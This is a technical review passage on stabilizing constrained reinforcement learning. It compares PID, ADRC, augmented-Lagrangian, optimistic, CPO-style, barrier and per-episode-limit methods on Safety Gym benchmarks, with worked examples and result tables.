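Stooke and colleagues found that under the plain update, cost oscillated or overshot and settled slowly in most of the Safety Gym environments they tried. They tested the proportional term on DoggoButton1, a button-pressing task with a four-legged robot, at cost limits of 50, 100, 150 and 200. With $K_I = 0.01$, both cost and reward oscillated under the plain update. Setting $K_P = 1$ damped the oscillations at all four limits, and the robot still earned good rewards. The plots show individual runs, so they are better for illustrating the effect than for measuring its size.

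The researchers ran a more systematic test on DoggoGoal2, a harder version of the walking task. They set the cost limit to 50 and varied $K_I$ over several orders of magnitude with $K_P$ at 0, 0.25 and 1. With either positive $K_P$, most oscillations shrank to the noise level for $K_I$ above $10^{-4}$, and rewards stayed relatively high for $K_I$ below $10^{-1}$. A designer could therefore choose $K_I$ from a range of about three orders of magnitude.

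The researchers plotted total violation, the sum of any cost above the limit over all training iterations, against final reward, averaging four runs per setting. Proportional control reached combinations of high reward and low total violation that no setting without it reached. It also lowered total violation on PointGoal1, CarButton1 and DoggoButton1 as long as $K_I$ was below $10^{-1}$. Above that, the integral term dominated and the proportional term made little difference.

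A high $K_I$ also removes the oscillations without a proportional term, but on DoggoButton1 it reduced reward because the weight $u$ kept jumping between its extremes. With $K_I = 0.001$ and proportional control, $u$ stayed fairly steady, so the agent could keep learning its task.

Adding the derivative term removed the overshoot on DoggoButton1 at a cost limit of 200, both from the plain update and from the version with proportional control. It also slowed the rise of cost towards the limit, as it did on two simpler tasks in which the researchers raised the limit partway through training. They consider the slower rise useful when people monitor a system as it learns, because it leaves more time to intervene.

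The researchers tuned the gains by hand and present their results as curves, without a table of scores. The experiments are good evidence that proportional control damps oscillation on these tasks, but it is less clear how much tuning a new task would need.

### Making the gains independent of reward size

Because the correct multiplier grows in proportion to the rewards, all three gains have to grow with it for training to behave the same way. Stooke and colleagues avoid this by multiplying the cost gradient by a factor $s$, which they recompute at every iteration:

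$$(1-u)\,\nabla J - u\, s\,\nabla J_C, \qquad s = \frac{\lVert \nabla J \rVert}{\lVert \nabla J_C \rVert}.$$

Reward and cost now influence the policy equally when the multiplier is 1. The two-route robot's reward and cost gradients are 4 and 50, so $s$ is 0.08 and the routes tie at a multiplier of 1. If the rewards grow tenfold, the reward gradient becomes 40 and $s$ becomes 0.8, so the routes still tie at 1. A multiplier of 1 is therefore also an obvious starting value, although the experiments started it at 0.

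The researchers trained a robot on PointGoal1 with rewards multiplied by 0.1, 1 and 10, using the same gains each time ($K_I = 0.001$ and $K_P = 0.1$). Without the factor, the cost curves differed greatly, and the multiplier for the largest rewards had not reached its full value by the end of training. With the factor, the curves were nearly identical. Tests on DoggoGoal2 without proportional control gave roughly the same result. An alternative factor, based on how much a reward update and a cost update would each change the policy's behavior, also worked but gave less uniform curves.

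### Later benchmarks

OmniSafe includes PID versions of PPO and TRPO in its comparison of final costs on 14 tasks. With the same ranges as before, where "near" means within 20% of the limit of 25, the counts are:

| Method | Well below | Near | Well above |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| PPO with PID | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| TRPO with PID | 7 | 7 | 0 |

PID control made little difference to PPO's final costs, which were lower than PPO-Lagrangian's on half of the tasks. It had a clearer effect on TRPO, reducing the final cost on nine of 14 tasks and the highest final cost from TRPO-Lagrangian's 59.6 to 30.0. But PID control also reduced reward on all eight navigation tasks with PPO and on six of them with TRPO.

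The standard deviation of final cost was smaller with PID on 11 of 14 tasks for PPO and on 10 for TRPO. That would fit with PID reducing oscillation, since the final cost of a steadier run depends less on when it stops. But OmniSafe's table has no explanation of what the standard deviations cover, so this is only suggestive.

Final costs are a poor test of a method whose main purpose is to improve training. Zhang and colleagues, in their paper on ADRC Lagrangian methods, measured cost throughout training instead. They combined three robots with four tasks and used five random seeds for each. With TRPO, PID control lowered the average training cost on ten of the 12 tasks. The eight tasks with wheeled robots gave these averages:

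| Task | TRPO-Lagrangian | TRPO with PID |
|---|---|---|
| Car Circle | 25.5 | 24.2 |
| Car Goal | 31.0 | 25.8 |
| Car Push | 27.6 | 23.9 |
| Car Button | 44.8 | 37.1 |
| Racecar Circle | 34.5 | 23.5 |
| Racecar Goal | 43.7 | 30.9 |
| Racecar Push | 31.2 | 24.5 |
| Racecar Button | 57.3 | 56.9 |

With PPO, PID control lowered the average on eight of 12 tasks. On Racecar Push it raised the average from 35.5 to 49.7, and the share of training episodes over the limit from 58% to 71%. With standard deviations of 16 and 20 over five seeds, that difference could be chance, and so could many of the improvements. (The results for two other algorithms, DDPG and TD3, are hard to use. The paper prints some of the same figures under both Car Push and Car Goal, with the plain and PID labels swapped.)

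*Saute RL* found no significant difference between PID control and TRPO-Lagrangian, even after considerable tuning. On its Car Goal task, both methods earned the same reward. PID control had a slightly lower average cost (13.7 compared with 16.7), but its worst 1% of episodes had costs of at least 83, compared with at least 64 for TRPO-Lagrangian.

### Do the gains transfer between tasks?

Zhang and colleagues call PID control fragile because it is highly sensitive to its gains and the same gains rarely work across tasks. This is compatible with the 2020 finding that proportional control makes $K_I$ easier to choose, because a wide range of good values on one task may not overlap with the range on another.

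For example, the two-route robot's swings die out almost immediately with $K_P = 0.01$ and $K_I = 0.001$. If another robot's cost responded only a tenth as strongly to the multiplier, the proportional term would damp the swings a tenth as much. With the same gains, each swing would be 44% as large as the one before, compared with 2% for the original robot. The designer would have to raise $K_P$, but usually can't know before training how strongly cost will respond. The factor $s$ corrects for the size of rewards, but not for every difference in how quickly policies learn.

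Sohrabi and colleagues found some support for the more optimistic view outside reinforcement learning. On a small classification problem with a known solution, the multipliers converged to their correct values only when $K_P$ was large enough, and raising it further widened the range of $K_I$ that worked. They suggest choosing a large $K_P$ first and then searching over $K_I$. But when they trained an image classifier under a limit on how many of its weights could be active, the classifier slightly exceeded the limit at very high values of $K_P$.

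They also explain why a standard optimizer is a poor substitute for PID control. Ordinary momentum, which carries part of each update over into the next, is mathematically the same as smoothed PI control with a negative $K_P$. It raises the multiplier more strongly when violations are shrinking and more weakly when they are growing. In their experiments, the oscillations also persisted with Adam, a momentum-based optimizer that several safe reinforcement learning codebases apply to the multiplier.

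Two groups report trouble with PID control in harder settings. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints*, tried it in an algorithm that reuses old experience, and the multiplier still oscillated. They point out that the integral term grows very quickly if the limit is tight and the first policy is unsafe. To limit this growth, they replace the integral's running total with a weighted average of past excesses. But this average fades to zero when cost stays at the limit, so cost has to stay somewhat above the limit to keep the multiplier positive.

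*LOCU* (2026) tested PID control with several constraints at once, each with its own multiplier. Only a narrow range of settings around $K_I = 10^{-3}$ kept costs fairly stable near their limits. This result comes from a single task, but tuning is plausibly difficult because a policy change that corrects one cost may disturb another.

Most of these criticisms come from researchers proposing a competing method, who had less reason to tune PID control carefully. PID control does need tuning, however. The plain update has one step size, while the PID version has three gains, two smoothing factors and a delay. *CSPO* (2026) describes the extra hyperparameters as a tradeoff for less oscillation and overshoot.

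### The limit as a setpoint

PID control changes how cost approaches the limit, but not where it ends up. The update rule treats the limit as a setpoint, which is the term Stooke and colleagues use for it. If training settles down, cost stops changing, so the derivative term is zero. The running total must also stop changing, so, as under the plain update, either cost is exactly at the limit or the multiplier is zero.

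Suppose the controller in the worked example starts with its stored total of 112, and the policy's cost stays at 20. Each batch reduces the total by 5, so after 23 batches the total is zero and cost no longer carries a penalty. If more cost brings more reward, the policy's cost then rises back towards the limit of 25. The derivative part slows this rise, but it falls to zero when cost levels off, so it can't keep cost below the limit permanently.

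The training averages reported by Zhang and colleagues fit this description. Judging by their figures, the cost limit was 25. On five of the eight tasks with wheeled robots, the average cost over the whole of training was between 23 and 26 for TRPO with PID control and between 25 and 35 for TRPO-Lagrangian. PID control removed much of the excess and brought the average close to the limit.

When training overshoots and leaves the cost below its limit, better control of the multiplier can raise the cost. Sohrabi and colleagues trained image classifiers in which at most 30% of the weights in each layer could be active. With the plain update, the multipliers grew too large and every layer ended between 5 and 28 percentage points below its limit. With proportional control, the layers ended between 1.7 points below and 0.1 points above, and test accuracy rose from 84.1% to 86.2%. This is plainly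 an improvement when the limit is on network size, but if the limit were on unsafe steps, the same improvement in control would lead to more unsafe steps.

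## Other methods of stabilizing training

PID control changes only how the multiplier responds to cost, and the designer has to tune its gains for each task. Other methods change the target for cost, the policy's objective or the way the policy updates, and some have no learned multiplier. They differ in how smoothly they train, but most still use the limit as the target for cost.

### ADRC: an observer and a moving target

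Active disturbance rejection control (ADRC) is a technique from control engineering that estimates whatever is disturbing a system and cancels it. Zhang and colleagues apply it to the multiplier. They model expected cost as an object that the multiplier pushes down:

$$\ddot{J}_C = f - \lambda.$$

The disturbance $f$ is everything apart from the multiplier that affects the acceleration of cost, including noise and the effect of reward. It can't be measured directly, but it equals the acceleration of cost plus the multiplier. For example, if cost accelerated by 1 while the multiplier was 3, the disturbance was 4. An observer is a small running calculation that keeps an estimate $\hat f$ and moves it towards $f$ at a rate $\omega_o$.

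The method also replaces the fixed limit with a reference $r$, which starts at the current cost and moves smoothly to the limit. If cost starts at $J_0$ and isn't changing yet, the reference after $t$ batches is

$$r(t) = d + (J_0 - d)(1 + c_r t)\,e^{-c_r t},$$

where $c_r$ sets the speed. With a limit of 25, a starting cost of 60 and $c_r = 0.1$, the reference is 50.8 after 10 batches, 39.2 after 20 and 26.4 after 50. An agent with a cost of 50 at batch 10 is therefore on schedule, although its cost is twice the limit. If the untrained robot starts with a cost of 5, the reference rises from below and is only 10.3 after 10 batches, so the controller resists a fast rise long before cost reaches the limit.

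The multiplier responds to the distance from the reference and cancels the estimated disturbance:

$$\lambda = k_1 (J_C - r) + k_2 (\dot J_C - \dot r) + \hat f - \ddot r.$$

Working out $\hat f$ and collecting terms gives

$$\lambda = (k_1 + \omega_o k_2)(J_C - r) + \omega_o k_1 \!\int (J_C - r)\,dt + (k_2 + \omega_o)(\dot J_C - \dot r) - \ddot r.$$

These are a proportional, an integral and a derivative part. If $r$ stays at $d$, its derivatives are zero and the rule is PID control. So the observer doesn't add a new kind of response. What is new is the moving reference and the choice of $\omega_o$, which the algorithm keeps above a bound that it estimates from how abruptly cost has changed so far. (Not every PID controller fits this form with positive gains. The paper's own PID baseline would need a negative $k_2$.)

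The choice of $\omega_o$ affects all three gains. With the default settings of $k_1 = 0.1$ and $k_2 = 0.01$, an $\omega_o$ of 10 would make the integral gain 1, which is 100 times the baseline's 0.01. Part of ADRC's advantage may therefore come from larger gains.

The theory also predicts weaker damping than it might appear to. With a perfect observer, the distance $e$ between cost and reference follows $\ddot e + k_2 \dot e + k_1 e = 0$, which is the damped oscillator again. With the default gains, each peak would be about 90% as high as the one before. If training is much smoother than that, the extra damping probably comes from something the model leaves out, such as the way the policy learns.

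### What ADRC achieved

The paper claims reductions of up to 74% in the share of training episodes over the limit, 89% in the size of violations and 67% in average cost. All three figures match one comparison with PID control, for PPO on Racecar Goal with $k_1$ lowered to 0.01. The share of episodes over the limit fell from 79.3% to 20.4%, the average excess from 23.9 to 2.5, and the average cost from 46.4 to 15.4.

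An appendix lists the same ADRC figures for a different algorithm and task, TRPO on Car Push. The appendix's entry for PPO on Racecar Goal implies reductions of 70%, 82% and 58%. With the default gains and five seeds, the reductions on Racecar Goal were 35%, 55% and 39%.

With TRPO, the improvement over PID control is more consistent. The eight tasks with wheeled robots gave these results over the whole of training:

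| Task | Episodes over limit, PID | Episodes over limit, ADRC | Average cost, ADRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car Circle | 41% | 18% | 16.2 |
| Car Goal | 45% | 29% | 20.5 |
| Car Push | 40% | 35% | 22.4 |
| Car Button | 69% | 53% | 29.6 |
| Racecar Circle | 38% | 24% | 17.3 |
| Racecar Goal | 49% | 34% | 22.0 |
| Racecar Push | 40% | 26% | 18.3 |
| Racecar Button | 87% | 80% | 45.0 |

The average cost was below the limit of 25 on six of the eight tasks. PID control had mostly brought it to between 23 and 26.

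Zhang and colleagues removed the moving reference and the adaptive $\omega_o$ one at a time to find out which component helps. For PPO on Racecar Goal, removing either one raised the average cost from 21.2 to about 35, still well below the 46.4 under PID control. On Car Button, PPO's average cost was about the same without the moving reference (58.2) as with it (58.7).

ADRC still needs some tuning. For PPO on Car Push, a $k_1$ of 1 gave an average cost of 48.3, which is worse than both PID control (34.7) and the plain update (25.9).

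The theory predicts that cost converges to the limit, but the final policies mostly ended below it. With ADRC, final costs averaged between 8 and 19 on Swimmer, Hopper and HalfCheetah. On Swimmer, the final cost with PPO was 22.4 under PID control and 16.8 under ADRC, and with TRPO it was 21.3 under PID control and 19.0 under ADRC. All three tasks are running tasks with a speed threshold, where even plain Lagrangian agents often finish well below the limit.

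The derivative part may also contribute, since its one-sided response turns noise into extra penalty. Its gain in ADRC is larger than $\omega_o$, so this penalty could keep cost below the limit even after the running total has fallen to zero.

The only navigation result for a final policy is different. Zhang and colleagues ran each trained Car Circle agent for one episode of 5,000 steps and counted 496 unsafe steps with the plain update, 320 with PID control and 132 with ADRC. Per 1,000 steps, that is 99, 64 and 26, so the ADRC agent was almost exactly at its limit, although one episode per agent is weak evidence.

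### A quadratic penalty

The augmented Lagrangian adds a penalty that grows with the square of the excess cost. While the constraint is active, the policy maximizes

$$J - \lambda\,(J_C - d) - \frac{\rho}{2}\,(J_C - d)^2,$$

where $\rho$ sets the strength of the extra penalty. The gradient of this objective is

$$\nabla J - \bigl(\lambda + \rho\,(J_C - d)\bigr)\nabla J_C.$$

With the quadratic penalty, the effective multiplier on the cost is $\lambda + \rho(J_C - d)$, the same as with a proportional term where $K_P = \rho$. The penalty therefore adds the same damping to the oscillator equation, and a large $\rho$ also amplifies noise in the measured cost. Platt and Barr's quadratic penalty worked in the same way.

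A PID controller holds the weight on cost fixed during each policy update, whereas the quadratic penalty is part of the objective, so its weight on cost changes as the policy changes.

This makes a large difference to a two-route robot that finds the best policy before every batch. Suppose $\lambda$ starts at 0 and $\rho$ is 0.01. The penalty per unit of cost reaches 0.08 when cost is 8 units over the limit, and beyond that point the penalty for taking the shortcut more often exceeds the extra reward. The robot therefore takes the shortcut 66% of the time, for a cost of 33. The standard update for this method uses $\rho$ as the step size, so it raises $\lambda$ by $0.01 \times 8 = 0.08$. The best policy for the next batch has a cost of exactly 25, and training has converged. With the plain update or PID control, the same robot alternated between costs of 50 and 0 forever.

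A neural network policy usually changes only a little between cost measurements, so the two methods should behave more alike in practice. Both settle at the cost limit because a running total still sets the Lagrange multiplier in the long run.

### A multiplier for every state

A limit on average cost needs one multiplier. Some researchers instead limit the expected future cost from every state separately, which requires a multiplier for each state. Continuous environments have infinitely many states, so a neural network has to supply the multipliers. But when training raises the multiplier at a dangerous state, the network's output also changes at safe states nearby. The network can also lose the penalty it learned for a hazard that the policy no longer visits.

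The augmented Lagrangian multiplier network (ALaM) is meant to make this stable. It comes from a separate paper by Zhang and colleagues, not the one on ADRC. ALaM applies a quadratic penalty to the excess in each state. It also changes how the multiplier network learns. For a state $x$ with excess future cost $e(x)$, it computes the target

$$\max\bigl(0,\; \lambda(x) + \rho\, e(x)\bigr)$$

and trains the network to match it. Earlier multiplier networks instead followed the gradient of the Lagrangian, which does not move each state's multiplier by the intended amount. ALaM updates the multiplier network only once every 200 policy updates, and raises $\rho$ by 1% whenever the overall violation is too large, up to a maximum of 5.

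The researchers tested ALaM on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks with five seeds. They built all the Lagrangian methods on soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm that learns from stored past experience. A single multiplier and a gradient-trained multiplier network both oscillated strongly. PID control and a quadratic penalty with a single multiplier reduced the oscillations, but often earned less reward. ALaM had steadier curves and the best overall combination of reward and cost at the end of training. When the researchers kept the quadratic penalty but trained the multiplier network by gradient ascent, the oscillations grew again.

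The learned multipliers also made physical sense. When the robot moved faster, the multipliers were lower inside obstacles, which it would leave sooner, and higher around them, where it would need more room to brake.

ALaM's results are learning curves and a summary that rescales the costs on each task, so they rank the methods but don't show how close ALaM comes to its limit. The limit was also much stricter than usual, because it capped discounted future cost at 0.1. With a discount factor of 0.99, that allows about one unsafe step in 1,000 instead of the usual 25. A robot already inside a hazard can't meet this limit, because it immediately incurs a cost of 1. The target for such a state keeps rising, just as a single multiplier does when no policy can meet the limit.

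ALaM also has a convergence proof, but it assumes that reward is concave and cost is convex in the policy, which generally isn't true of neural network policies.

### Optimistic updates

Averaging results over several training runs can hide oscillation. *ReLOAD* gives the example of a simulated walker with an upper limit on its height. Learning looked stable in the average, but in a single run the agent alternated between walking normally and lying on the ground.

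The method's fix is easiest to see in a game with two variables. One player chooses $x$ to make the product $xy$ small, and the other chooses $y$ to make it large. The solution is $x = y = 0$. The two-route robot example has the same form. If $q$ is the robot's share of shortcuts minus 0.5 and $\mu$ is the multiplier minus 0.08, the Lagrangian is $8 - 50q\mu$. Apart from a change of units, $x$ is therefore the excess cost and $y$ is the difference between the multiplier and its correct value.

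With a step size of 0.3, the plain updates are

$$x \leftarrow x - 0.3\,y, \qquad y \leftarrow y + 0.3\,x.$$

An optimistic update uses twice the current gradient minus the previous one. In this game, that means replacing $y$ in the first rule with $2y - y_{\text{prev}}$, and $x$ in the second with $2x - x_{\text{prev}}$. Starting from $x = 1$ and $y = 0$, the distance from the solution develops like this:

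| Step | Plain updates | Optimistic updates |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 1.24 | 0.86 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.66 |
| 20 | 2.37 | 0.39 |
| 40 | 5.60 | 0.14 |

Plain updates spiral outwards because each player responds to the other's current position, which has changed by the next step. Optimistic updates extrapolate the latest change. After two optimistic steps, $x$ has fallen from 1 to 0.82, so the next update of $y$ uses $2 \times 0.82 - 1 = 0.64$ instead of 0.82, and $y$ rises more slowly. For the robot, this means the multiplier stops rising sooner because cost is already falling.

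An optimistic multiplier adds the latest change in excess cost to its usual update. Over time, these changes add up to the current excess cost, apart from a constant, so the method is the same as PI control with equal proportional and integral gains.

*ReLOAD* proves that one optimistic player isn't always enough, so making only the multiplier optimistic and leaving the reinforcement learning algorithm alone can fail. In this game, the players then keep circling. PID control can still succeed because it can use a proportional gain larger than its integral gain. If the proportional gain is three times the integral gain in this game, the distance shrinks by about 11% per step even though $x$ follows the plain rule.

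*ReLOAD* proves that the last iterate converges when both players use optimistic updates and the step size is small enough. The proof treats the CMDP as a problem over occupancy measures and assumes exact gradients. The paper also reports that the method improved on strong baselines in continuous control experiments. The method's final policy solves the constrained problem, so its cost equals the limit if the limit binds.

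*Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (2026) is part of the same line of theory. The regularized algorithm of Müller and colleagues is another way to get a reliable final policy, because regularization adds the curvature that a linear trade-off lacks.

### A fresh solution at every update

CPO has no running total at all. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Exploration Using Extra Safety Budget in Constrained Policy Optimization*, give its update in the following form, where $\Delta$ is the change in the policy's parameters:

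$$\max_{\Delta}\; g_r^{\top}\Delta \quad \text{subject to} \quad (J_C - d) + g_c^{\top}\Delta \le 0, \qquad \tfrac{1}{2}\Delta^{\top} H \Delta \le \delta.$$

CPO takes the step with the largest predicted gain in reward, as long as predicted cost stays within the limit and the policy's behavior, as measured using the matrix $H$, doesn't change too much. The solution contains a penalty weight like $\lambda$, but CPO recalculates it from the current cost and gradients at each update, so there is no accumulated penalty to cause the quarter-cycle delay. If no permitted step would meet the limit, CPO ignores reward and takes the largest permitted step that reduces cost.

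CPO still exceeded the limit by a wide margin on Safety Gym, which Ray and colleagues blamed on approximation errors. The theory behind CPO does limit the cost of the next policy, but the bound has an extra term:

$$J_C(\pi') \;\le\; J_C(\pi) + \text{predicted change} + \frac{2\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}\, D.$$

Here $D$ is the average difference between the two policies' action probabilities, and $\epsilon$ reflects how much a single action can affect future cost. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the fraction is $19{,}800\,\epsilon$. Even if $\epsilon$ and $D$ are both 0.01, the extra term is about 2, while the usual limit of 25 unsafe steps per 1,000 is about 2.5 when discounted. Enforcing the full bound would rule out most useful updates, so the practical algorithm omits the extra term. It also replaces the true change in cost with a linear estimate from a limited number of episodes.

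These errors don't necessarily cancel out. Suppose CPO predicts that each update will bring cost to 25, but the result is always 10 higher. Cost then stays at 35, because CPO doesn't use earlier prediction errors to correct later updates. A learned multiplier would keep rising until the excess was gone. This may be why the Lagrangian agents ended closer to the limit than CPO did, even though they oscillated.

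### Switching and barriers

CRPO's rule is even simpler. It takes a reward step when cost is within the limit, usually plus a small tolerance, and a cost step otherwise. If each step changes the two-route robot's cost by 2 units, a cost that starts at 24 rises to 26, falls back to 24, and keeps alternating. The swings are only as large as the steps because the rule responds to the current cost, not an accumulated penalty.

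The level at which cost settles depends on the relative size of the cost and reward steps. If a cost step lowers cost by 6 and a reward step raises it by 2, the two balance when a quarter of the batches are over the limit. With measurement noise of 7 units, that happens at an expected cost of about 20. This could explain why CRPO stayed well below the limit in the experiments by Fan and colleagues. But in the ALaM experiments, which used a much stricter limit, Zhang and colleagues found that CRPO severely violated the limit on harder tasks.

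Barrier methods approach the limit from inside. Interior-point policy optimization (IPO) adds a logarithm of the unused cost to the objective:

$$J + \frac{1}{t}\,\log(d - J_C).$$

The resulting penalty per unit of cost is $1/\bigl(t(d - J_C)\bigr)$, which grows without bound as cost nears the limit. For the two-route robot, the penalty reaches 0.08 when cost is $12.5/t$ below the limit, so cost ends at 12.5 with $t = 1$, at 22.5 with $t = 5$ and at 24.4 with $t = 20$. The penalty depends only on the current cost, so it adjusts without delay.

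A logarithmic barrier is undefined at or above the cost limit, so the policy has to start below the limit. Noise can also make the barrier undefined when the true cost is below the limit. At a true cost of 22.5, measurement noise of 7 units would put more than a third of batches over the limit.

Zhang and colleagues included IPO in their comparison on two running tasks, with three seeds. On HalfCheetah, its final cost averaged 16.1. On Hopper, 52% of training episodes exceeded the limit, but the average excess was 1.7, compared with 5.5 for the plain Lagrangian method RCPO. IPO's final cost on Hopper was 27.6, slightly above the limit, although in theory the method should stay within it.

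### Loosening the limit early in training

A strict limit can stop an agent from learning its task. Xu and colleagues give the example of a robot that avoids obstacles so carefully at first that it learns a long detour and never finds the direct route. Their method, ESB-CPO, gives CPO an extra safety budget that starts large and shrinks during training.

The extra budget depends on whether an update makes unsafe actions more or less likely. If it makes them less likely, the algorithm counts a larger reduction in cost than CPO would, which leaves more room for increasing reward. An update that makes them more likely tightens the constraint. Suppose cost is 60 and the limit is 25. CPO looks for a step that reduces predicted cost by 35, and if no such step exists, it ignores reward. With an extra budget of 30, a reduction of 5 is enough, and the rest of the step can improve reward.

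A factor $\alpha$ controls the size of the budget, which is proportional to $\alpha/(1-\alpha)$. This ratio is 9 at $\alpha = 0.9$ and 0.11 at $\alpha = 0.1$. The budget applies only to states reached after an episode has used up its cost limit, so it no longer applies once the policy is safe.

Xu and colleagues compared ESB-CPO with CPO, TRPO-Lagrangian and another safe method on two tasks from Safety Gym and two from Gronauer's benchmark. ESB-CPO earned about as much reward as the best safe baseline, or more. In the task where a drone flies in a circle, its reward and cost were close to those of unconstrained TRPO at first, and its cost then fell gradually to the limit. On all four tasks, its final cost met the limit or came very close to it. In a direct comparison with CPO on two of the tasks, ESB-CPO earned clearly more reward at a slightly higher cost.

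A small excess at the end would fit the formula $\alpha = \tanh(k e^{\lambda})$, where $k$ is a fixed setting and $\lambda$ is a multiplier that falls during training but can't go below zero. So $\alpha$ never falls below $\tanh k$, and some extra budget remains as long as the policy still has unsafe episodes.

ESB-CPO is designed to allow the early overshoot that ADRC and PID control are meant to reduce. It is therefore better suited to simulators than to physical robots, as is the low starting multiplier in the experiments by Spoor and colleagues.

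## What a limit on average cost leaves open

A policy whose average cost equals the limit can still exceed that limit in half of its episodes. If the two-route robot takes the shortcut in half of its episodes, its average cost is 25, but each of those episodes has a cost of 50.

The constrained problem doesn't favor policies that stay within the limit in every episode. Suppose the robot could also take half of the shortcut, for a reward of 8 at a cost of 25. If it did so in every episode, it would never exceed the limit. Its average reward and cost would be the same as if it picked one of the two full routes at random, so both policies are optimal. Better control of the multiplier doesn't help, because the multiplier responds only to the average cost.

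### How often trained agents exceed the limit

Most benchmark tables report average costs, which don't show this spread. Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026), in *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization*, also report how often episodes exceeded the limit and the cost of those episodes. They used six running tasks and 16 navigation tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, including four circle tasks among the navigation tasks, with a cost limit of 25. They trained five agents per task with each method and tested each agent for 1,000 episodes.

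Their own method, utility-constrained policies (UCP), limits the excess in each episode instead of the average cost. They compared it with several variants, three of which limit the average. One of these, UCP-NA, is an ordinary Lagrangian agent built on SAC, except that its networks predict the whole distribution of future reward and cost. These are the results for CarPush1, the easier task in which the Car robot pushes a box:

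| Variant | Constraint applies to | Reward | Average cost | Episodes above 25 | Average cost of those episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCP-NA | average cost | 13.9 | 25.3 | 40.8% | 53.0 |
| UCP-NR-Mean | average cost | 13.5 | 26.6 | 43.5% | 53.0 |
| UCP-Mean | average cost | 12.0 | 20.5 | 34.7% | 46.9 |
| UCP | excess in each episode | 11.3 | 9.4 | 13.0% | 35.9 |
| UCP-NR | excess in each episode | 10.6 | 2.0 | 1.1% | 42.5 |

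(All variants except UCP-NA show the agent how much of its allowance is left. "NR" means that the agent trained with a single limit. UCP and UCP-Mean trained with a different limit in each episode.)

More than a third of UCP-Mean's episodes exceeded the limit, with an average cost of 46.9, even though its average of 20.5 across all episodes looks safe. The remaining episodes must have averaged about 6.5.

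UCP-NA had a similar spread elsewhere. Its average cost was within 20% of the limit on ten of the 12 navigation tasks that weren't circle tasks. On those ten, between 31% and 46% of episodes exceeded the limit, and those episodes had an average cost of 53 to 68.

How often an agent exceeds the limit can also be misleading on its own. On PointCircle2, UCP-Mean had an average cost of 25.4 and exceeded the limit in only 14% of episodes, but the average cost of those episodes was 126. On the Ant running task, UCP exceeded the limit in 40% of episodes, but their average cost was only 27.6. Someone worried about severe episodes would prefer the Ant result, even though the agent exceeded the limit almost three times as often.

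### Limiting the worst fraction of episodes

One remedy is to constrain the conditional value at risk, which is the average cost of the worst episodes, such as the worst 10%. If the two-route robot takes the shortcut in at least 10% of episodes, the worst 10% all cost 50. To lower their average to 25, it has to take the shortcut in only 5% of episodes. Its overall average cost is then 2.5 and its reward 6.2, compared with a reward of 8 under the ordinary constraint. If the constraint covers the worst half of episodes, the robot can take the shortcut 25% of the time, for an average cost of 12.5 and a reward of 7.

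If a policy keeps the average cost of its worst 10% of episodes at or below 25, fewer than 10% of its episodes exceed 25, because otherwise that average would exceed 25 too. But this limit doesn't cap the cost of any single episode. If 1% of episodes have a cost of 250 and the rest have a cost of zero, the worst 10% still average 25.

Worst-case soft actor-critic (WCSAC) uses this measure in a Lagrangian method. *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2024) describes it as SAC-Lagrangian with conditional value at risk in place of expected cost, which makes the degree of caution adjustable. The multiplier steers the cost of the worst episodes towards the limit, so the overall average should end up below it. The cost of the worst episodes is harder to measure than the average, because a batch of 13 episodes contains only one or two from the worst tenth.

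In their paper on conservative distributional reinforcement learning, Zhang and colleagues tested final policies for 100 episodes each on two goal tasks with a cost limit of 25. PPO-Lagrangian, TRPO-Lagrangian and SAC-Lagrangian all had median costs below the limit, but the researchers say half of the episodes were still dangerous. That is probably a little overstated, since a median below 25 means that at most half exceeded the limit. WCSAC had fewer violations but got much less reward. The example of the two-route robot shows why some loss of reward is unavoidable if the most rewarding behavior also has the highest cost.

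### Showing the agent its remaining allowance

To keep every episode within a limit, an agent generally has to know how much cost it has already incurred. Moghimi and Ávila Pires illustrate this with a task that has only one state. At each step, the agent either continues and gains 1 or stops and gains nothing, and its total should be at most 1. The best plan is to continue once and then stop, but the agent can't tell from the state whether it has already continued. A policy without memory can meet the limit only on average, by continuing with a probability of about one half at every step. Its total is then 0 in half of its episodes, 1 in a quarter, and 2 or more in the remaining quarter.

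*Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) adds the missing information to the state, so the policy sees how much of its allowance is left along with its sensor readings. The agent earns its normal reward until the allowance runs out, then receives a large fixed penalty instead at every later step. The method has no multiplier, so designers can use any standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

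The aim is to satisfy the constraint with probability one. The agent never exceeds its allowance if that is possible, the penalty is high enough, and training finds the best policy. With a limit of 25, the two-route robot would have to take the detour every time and earn a reward of 6. If it could take half of the shortcut, it would do so in every episode and earn 8.

Training doesn't achieve this in practice. Moghimi and Ávila Pires trained PPO with Sauté RL on their 16 navigation tasks, and its average cost was above 25 on six of them, including 40.0 on CarButton2. An average above 25 means at least some episodes exceeded the limit. They point out that the penalty is the same for a small violation as for a large one, so the agent learns little from it. Once the allowance has run out, further unsafe steps don't increase the penalty.

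Simmer, the method in *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (2022), has the same aim. According to Moghimi and Ávila Pires, it uses a similar penalty but changes the limit in stages during training.

Another option is to end the episode as soon as its cost exceeds the limit. If each unsafe step costs 1, this caps the cost at 26, one above the limit. In the same comparison, PPO with early termination had an average cost of 25.9 on both CarButton tasks, which suggests that nearly every episode exceeded the limit, though only by 1. Early termination also requires a safe way to stop, which a real robot may not have.

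### Penalizing only the excess

UCP shows the agent its allowance too, but its penalty grows with the size of the violation. With $C$ for the cost of one episode, its constraint is

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\max(0,\; C - d)\bigr] \le 0.$$

UCP's excess can't be negative, so it averages zero only if almost every episode stays within the limit. Under the ordinary constraint, an episode that costs 0 offsets one that costs 50. For the robot that takes each route half the time, the average excess is 0 under the ordinary constraint and 12.5 under UCP.

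To apply this penalty, the agent has to predict the distribution of its future cost, not just the average. Suppose it has 5 units of its cost budget left and expects to incur 4 more on average. If it will certainly incur 4, it needs no penalty. If it will incur either 0 or 8 with equal probability, its expected excess is 1.5. UCP's cost network therefore predicts 100 quantiles of future cost.

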